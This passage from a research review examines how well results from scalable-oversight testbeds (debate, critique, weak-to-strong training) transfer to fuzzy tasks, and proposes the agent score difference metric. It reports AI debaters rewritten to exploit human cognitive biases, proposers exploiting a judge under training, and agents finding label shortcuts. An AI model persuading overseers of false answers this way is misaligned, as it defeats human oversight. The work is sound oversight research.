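| Debate without training | Stories hidden from the judge | Problems in full view | In part | No | In part | Not tested |
| Debate with long arguments | Small puzzles | Physics problems argued by people | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No |
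| Oversight of ever stronger models | Counting game | Four oversight games | In part | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Debate training | Nearly saturated mathematics | Harder mathematics | In part | Not tested | Yes | In part |
| Critique of answers | Sums, logic, sorting, reading quiz | Summaries | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | In part |
| Critique of code | Planted bugs | Natural bugs | Yes | No | In part | In part |
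| Weak-to-strong training | Language benchmarks | Chat preferences | Yes | No | No | Not tested |
| Weak-to-strong methods found by AI agents | Small models | Production model | No | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Learning without reliable labels | Standard datasets | Datasets with an added difficulty | In part | No | No | No |
| Debate before different judges | Model judges | Human judges | In part | In part | In part | In part |

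The direction of the effect carried over fully in three of the nine cases where anyone tested it, and in part in five more. Its size didn't carry over fully in any of seven cases, and the ranking of methods carried over fully in one of six. Fifteen of the 44 entries are "not tested", mostly because a team tried only one method in the more natural setting or used a measure that can't be compared with the earlier one.

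Transfer could easily be worse than this for the work oversight methods are meant for. None of the more natural settings is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. Summaries and chat preferences are fuzzy, but ordinary human ratings served as the answer key. Some of the other rows compare two fairly artificial tasks that differ in an important property, such as whether the judge can see the evidence.

The table also can't show how many good methods researchers gave up on too early, because teams usually try a method in a natural setting only after it has worked in an artificial one. If a method fails on puzzles but would have helped people judge research plans, researchers probably won't find out.

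### Ten properties and how to check them

Most of these failures can be traced to something the artificial setting lacked. That suggests ten properties a testbed needs, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Property | Main case behind it | Check | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap of the right kind | Debate with and without hidden evidence | Show the judge everything the debaters see, and measure whether the critic is more accurate than the judge | Partly controlled |
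| Room to improve | Two studies of debate training | Train once on the known answers and see whether accuracy rises | One comparison, with many differences |
| Training pressure | Debate training | Track the judge's reliability as training or selection gets stronger | Controlled |
| Natural errors | Planted and natural bugs | Score planted errors, natural errors and sound work separately | Comparisons that conflict |
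| Systematic overseer mistakes | Weak-to-strong training on planted mistakes | Keep the error rate fixed and change which items the overseer gets wrong | Controlled |
| No shortcut to the label | AI agents' search for weak-to-strong methods | Reward an AI agent for predicting the labels without the intended skill | Found directly, in one study |
| Unbalanced and unanswerable items | Altered datasets | Vary the share of good items in both directions, and add items with no settled answer | Controlled, on small models |
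| Ambiguous and correlated subtasks | Claims about film reviews | Present one finding in several different wordings and see whether confidence rises | Mostly argument |
| Sufficient problem size | Physics debates | Hide one error in longer and longer arguments until debaters stop finding it | Mostly argument |
| The right kind of judge | Debates judged by people and models | Show people a sample of the same transcripts and compare individual verdicts | Direct but small comparisons |

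### Where researchers changed one thing at a time

The evidence for training pressure is good because the judge and the problems stayed the same while the proposer trained against them. Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge compare two solutions instead of rating one. This was a reasonable change to try, but the proposer exploited this judge faster because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

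The clearest evidence on systematic mistakes comes from the experiments that planted different patterns of wrong labels at the same error rate. More recently, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested people in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had two AI debaters accuse different suspects in a detective story, one of whom was guilty, and then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. Different versions were longer, used more jargon, contained fallacies or relied on anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first.

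Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would normally win half its debates would win about 59% of them with these tactics. The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own.

The experiment may understate how well debate works, because the other side's speeches stayed the same. The opponent therefore could not point out a new fallacy, which is one of the main reasons for having an opponent. The team also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges. On the other hand, nobody had trained the debaters against human judges, and training might find more effective tactics than these four.

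Researchers can use the same design on fuzzy tasks, since they can see whether verdicts depend on the style without knowing the right answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that robustness to systematic error is a separate requirement from robustness to noise, so asking more people wouldn't solve the problem.

Average accuracy can also hide systematic mistakes. When Carro and colleagues assigned beliefs to their model judges, debate barely changed GPT-5.2's average accuracy, which went from 51.5% to 52.5%. But among the judges with a false belief, accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same figure rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Overseers who start out wrong need help most, so studies should report results for them separately.

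The evidence on unbalanced and unanswerable items also comes from controlled experiments, but the models were small, and imbalance did harm in only some conditions. This is a good reason to include such items in a test, but not to assume that every method will fail on them.

### Where the evidence is a looser comparison

In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the most obvious measure of a capability gap, how many more problems the debater can solve than the judge, did not predict where debate would help. On the programming problems, debate helped with Qwen3.5-122B, which solved 8.5 percentage points more than its judge, but made no difference with Qwen3.5-35B, which solved 13.2 points more than its judge. Comparing how well the critic and the judge classify finished answers predicted debate's benefit better, at least on the study's five pairings.

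The evidence that a testbed needs models with room to improve comes mainly from the two studies of debate training, which differed in too many ways to isolate a cause. But checking for that room is useful whatever the cause. Wang trained the same two small models on correct answers instead of a judge's verdicts. The larger model became 5.4 points more accurate, so it had room to improve, but training on the judges' verdicts hadn't produced this gain. The smaller one gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. A researcher who had tested only the smaller model might have blamed the judges for its lack of progress, even though training on correct answers didn't clearly improve it either.

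Wang's results also show that researchers should be careful which accuracy they measure. In one run, the share of right answers among the smaller model's training samples rose from 23% to 47%, mostly because training made its answers less random. Its accuracy on new problems, when it gave its most likely answer, hardly changed.

Planted bugs were harder to find than natural ones in one study and easier in another, so there is probably no general rule for converting scores on planted errors into scores on natural ones. Each testbed therefore needs some natural errors of its own.

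AI agents found some shortcuts that the researchers had not anticipated, which is a good reason to have agents search for shortcuts before a study begins. Finding none is only moderately reassuring, since a later model might find one.

A testbed needs the right comparison as well as the right judge. Recchia and colleagues recommend checking whether people do better with an oversight method than by simply accepting the AI's answer. They cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Accepting the AI's answer is hard to beat while models are mostly right. A method that fails this comparison today could still be valuable later, when a model's mistakes are more dangerous.

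### Where the case is mostly argument

The objection about correlated evidence is convincing, but nobody has yet shown how much such evidence harms an oversight method in practice. A simple first test would be to repeat one finding in different words and see whether the overseer becomes more confident. Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder test, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance.

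Problem size has slightly better support, since voting on moves in Checkers Jumping broke down suddenly as the game grew. But that failure came from repeated mistakes, not from an error hidden in a long argument. For debate, the worry about size still rests on worked examples and theory.

A testbed with all ten properties would be realistic, but if a method failed on it, nobody would know which property was responsible. It makes more sense to add the properties one at a time at first, as Canavan and colleagues did, and then combine several. Combinations matter because real work will have more than one of these difficulties, and a remedy for one may fail when another is present.

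### A task that nobody can score

Most of these checks need some tasks that people can score. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which developers want an AI system to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

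A developer can measure progress on the proxy but can't directly measure whether it transfers to a task that nobody can score. Somebody would have to grade the experiments that the system designs, and if those grades are systematically wrong, the conclusion about transfer will be wrong too.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways around this. Researchers could learn enough about how models generalise to predict the outcome without measuring it. They could also get better at evaluating the true task, for instance by using an oversight method. Using an oversight method this way is circular if the aim is to test that same method, because its own verdicts would be the evidence that it is reliable.

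Canavan and colleagues imagine a developer using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. The developer would have no labelled examples to test the method on, and might not discover that it didn't work until it failed catastrophically.

Researchers can still collect indirect evidence. If results on crisp tasks predict results on many different fuzzy tasks that someone can score, it becomes more plausible that they also predict results on fuzzy tasks that nobody can score. This is an extrapolation, and its strength depends on how closely the scored tasks resemble the unscored ones.

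### Tasks that are hard only for novices

Bowkis and colleagues suggest, as one stand-in, a fuzzy task that experts can judge easily but novices can't. This is sandwiching applied to fuzzy tasks. For example, people without legal training might use a debate to choose the better of two legal opinions.

The main advantage is that researchers can run this test now, at whatever size they can afford. They can choose work with ambiguous parts and train debaters against the novices. They can also repeat the test whenever a new model comes out.

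It leaves out errors that experts share. It may also leave out the kind of mistake that makes a task hard to supervise. Novices who know nothing about contract law will mostly guess, so their errors are noisy, whereas experts who believe a wrong theory are confident and agree with their colleagues. Researchers could partly correct for this by choosing topics on which novices have strong misconceptions, then checking that most novices give the same wrong answer before they receive any help.

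The cases also omit AI systems that know more than the experts. If experts know how to judge the work, they have probably written about it, and the model may have been trained on what they wrote. Its advantage over the novice then comes from recalling human knowledge. A system that surpassed the experts would rely on knowledge that people lack, and would have no human text to cite in support of it.

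Researchers may also be tempted to make the task less fuzzy by removing items the experts disagree on, as several teams have done with other datasets.

### Questions that research has since settled

The other stand-in uses research questions that were open when a model's training data ended but have since been settled. Overseers and models work without the answer, which comes from the later findings. For example, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes and code from a completed project and comparing their continuation of the project with what people did.

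Such questions can reveal a mistake that every expert shared. If someone had tested an oversight method on physicists in 1880, the experiments of 1887 would have exposed an error that no panel of experts at the time could have found.

But settled questions differ from open ones in that somebody found a decisive experiment for them, and the open questions that matter most for safety may not have one. Successful projects are also more likely to be published. A judge who was optimistic about every proposal could therefore do well on a set of published successes but badly on real proposals, most of which might fail.

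A known outcome is also weak evidence of how good the judgement was. If the evidence available at the time favoured one theory by 70% to 30% and the other turned out to be right, an overseer who chose the favoured theory judged well but scores zero. Such luck averages out only over many questions. With 50 questions, the difference between a group that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time has a standard error of about 9.5 points, nearly as large as the 10-point difference.

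Fifty suitable questions may already be hard to find, and every new model with later training data makes some of them unusable. Bowkis and colleagues point out that weaker models with earlier cutoffs leave more questions to choose from. But the results would then describe weaker models. Answers may also leak into the training data before publication, since researchers often discuss results in talks or early drafts.

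The two stand-ins would be more useful together. Researchers could ask experts who hadn't heard the outcome to judge the settled questions. Any question that most of them got confidently wrong would be a rare example of a task on which human judgement was systematically mistaken and the answer is now known. Helping on those questions would be a much more relevant test of an oversight method than helping novices with contract law. One or two surprising outcomes wouldn't prove much, however, because sensible experts can agree on a reasonable prediction that turns out to be wrong.

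### What judge accuracy does not measure

Suppose a judge believes whatever the AI system says. If the system is right 90% of the time, so is the judge, although no oversight has taken place. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use an example like this to argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. They propose the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth:

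ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge assigns to the right answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge assigns to the wrong answer after an AI has argued for that one in a separate run. Because the two numbers come from different runs, they don't have to add up to 1.

If the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 in one run and the wrong answer 0.6 in the other, ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or 0.29. A system trained to convince this judge would do somewhat better by being truthful. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and ASD is 0, even though accuracy may be 90%. If ASD is negative, the method rewards lying.

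Judge accuracy therefore depends partly on how often today's models choose to argue for the right answer. ASD depends on what the oversight method would reward, which matters more if developers plan to use the method for training. ASD also avoids the dispute over what a consultant should do when experiments compare consultancy with debate, because it always measures both arguing for the right answer and arguing for the wrong one. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript in both cases, so ASD is another way to express the judge's accuracy.

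Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The stronger models that argued before it had a calculator in some versions, and the judge never did. To avoid infinite values, the researchers used a version of ASD that works out at twice the difference between the two probabilities, so the example above would score 0.4. The average scores were:

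| Method | ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The most striking result is consultancy's low score. The judge was far easier to fool when it could question a consultant than when it had no help. Debate scored only slightly higher than the unaided judge, and the researchers describe the experiment as a demonstration.

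ASD doesn't remove the basic obstacle, because researchers still need to know which answer is true. It also depends on how well a model lies when told to. Researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the wrong answers and instructed models to defend them. Kenton and colleagues found that a proposer instructed to give wrong answers made unexplained leaps and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. A judge might easily resist such a model but still believe one that had learned to deceive through training. A high ASD from prompted models is therefore weaker evidence than one from models trained against the judge.

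An average can also hide rare but serious failures. If a method strongly rewards truth on 99 questions and rewards a lie about dangerous code on the hundredth, its average ASD will still be high. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well.

### Testing whether a ranking carries over

It is fairly easy to test whether a ranking of protocols carries over from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones, because the chance of a lucky match is simple to calculate. Three protocols can finish in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so if the two sets of results were unrelated, the rankings would still match one time in six. With four protocols, they would match by chance one time in 24, and with five, one time in 120.

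These figures are right only if every order was possible. In both studies of debate training, training on known answers did best, debate came next, and training without a critic did worst. This is the only "yes" in the ranking column above. But training on known answers was almost certain to come first, so only the order of the other two was in doubt, and that would match by chance half the time.

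A near match is much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose researchers rank four protocols and count a result as a success even if two neighbours in the ranking have swapped places. There are three pairs of neighbours, so 4 of the 24 possible orders count as a success, including the exact match. This raises the chance of succeeding by luck from 1 in 24 to 1 in 6.

Noise creates the opposite problem, because even a perfect testbed could fail the test. Suppose debate is really 2 points better than a single critique on a fuzzy task, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2 points. The measured accuracies would put the two in the right order only about 76% of the time. A standard error of 2 points at an accuracy of 75% requires about 470 items. Two experts each scoring all 470 items would need about 450 hours in total, at the 29 minutes per question that clinicians needed for *FindTheFlaws*.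 They would do this only once, since the same scores can be used for every protocol.

Adding more fuzzy tasks provides less evidence if they all rank the protocols in the same order for a shared reason, such as using the same judges. A testbed that matches the order on one of three such tasks will match it on all three. With three protocols, the chance of a lucky match on all three tasks is then one in six, rather than the one in 216 it would be if the tasks' orders were independent.

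### Fixing the predictions first

A convincing study would need to fix its predictions before anyone collected results on the fuzzy tasks, as Wang's work shows. Wang compared eight measures of a judge, taken before training, to see which best predicted how badly the judge would later be fooled. On the eight pairings used for this search, the best measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the outcome, compared with 0.76 for a simpler measure, how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. Wang then fixed the best measure's formula and tested it on three new judges. The result was inconclusive and didn't favour that measure over the simpler one.

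A study of transfer to fuzzy tasks could work like this:

1. **Choose the protocols.** The team picks five with no obvious winner, such as an unaided judge, open consultancy, a single critique, a debate with rebuttals, and a version that splits the task into subquestions.
2. **Run them on crisp tasks.** Between them, the tasks should have as many of the ten properties as possible. The team trains the debaters and critics against the judge, or at least selects their most persuasive outputs.
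3. **Publish the predictions.** For the fuzzy tasks, the team states which protocols will beat the unaided judge, by how much and in what order. It predicts a tie where two protocols are very close. It also describes how each protocol will fail and what the failure would look like in a transcript.
4. **Collect the verdicts.** Novices use each protocol to judge fuzzy work, such as pairs of research proposals. Two panels of experts judge the same work separately, without seeing any debates or critiques.
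5. **Compare the results.** The team scores its predictions against those of a simple rule, such as "no protocol makes any difference". It reports items on which the panels agree separately from those on which they don't.

The items that divide the expert panels deserve as much attention as the others. They have no reliable ground truth, so the team can't calculate accuracy on them, but it can check whether novices become more confident than the experts' disagreement justifies and whether they change their verdicts when the team swaps the order of two arguments. If the predictions hold only where the experts agree, the testbed works only for the easier part of the fuzzy task.

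Researchers could later carry out some of the research proposals to see whether the experts had been right. A few outcomes would provide little evidence about individual proposals, but outcomes collected over several years could show how often the two panels had agreed on a mistake.

If the predicted order turns out to be wrong, the team will want to improve its crisp tasks and try again. It would then need new fuzzy tasks, because a testbed adjusted until it matched the old ones could still fail to predict results on others.
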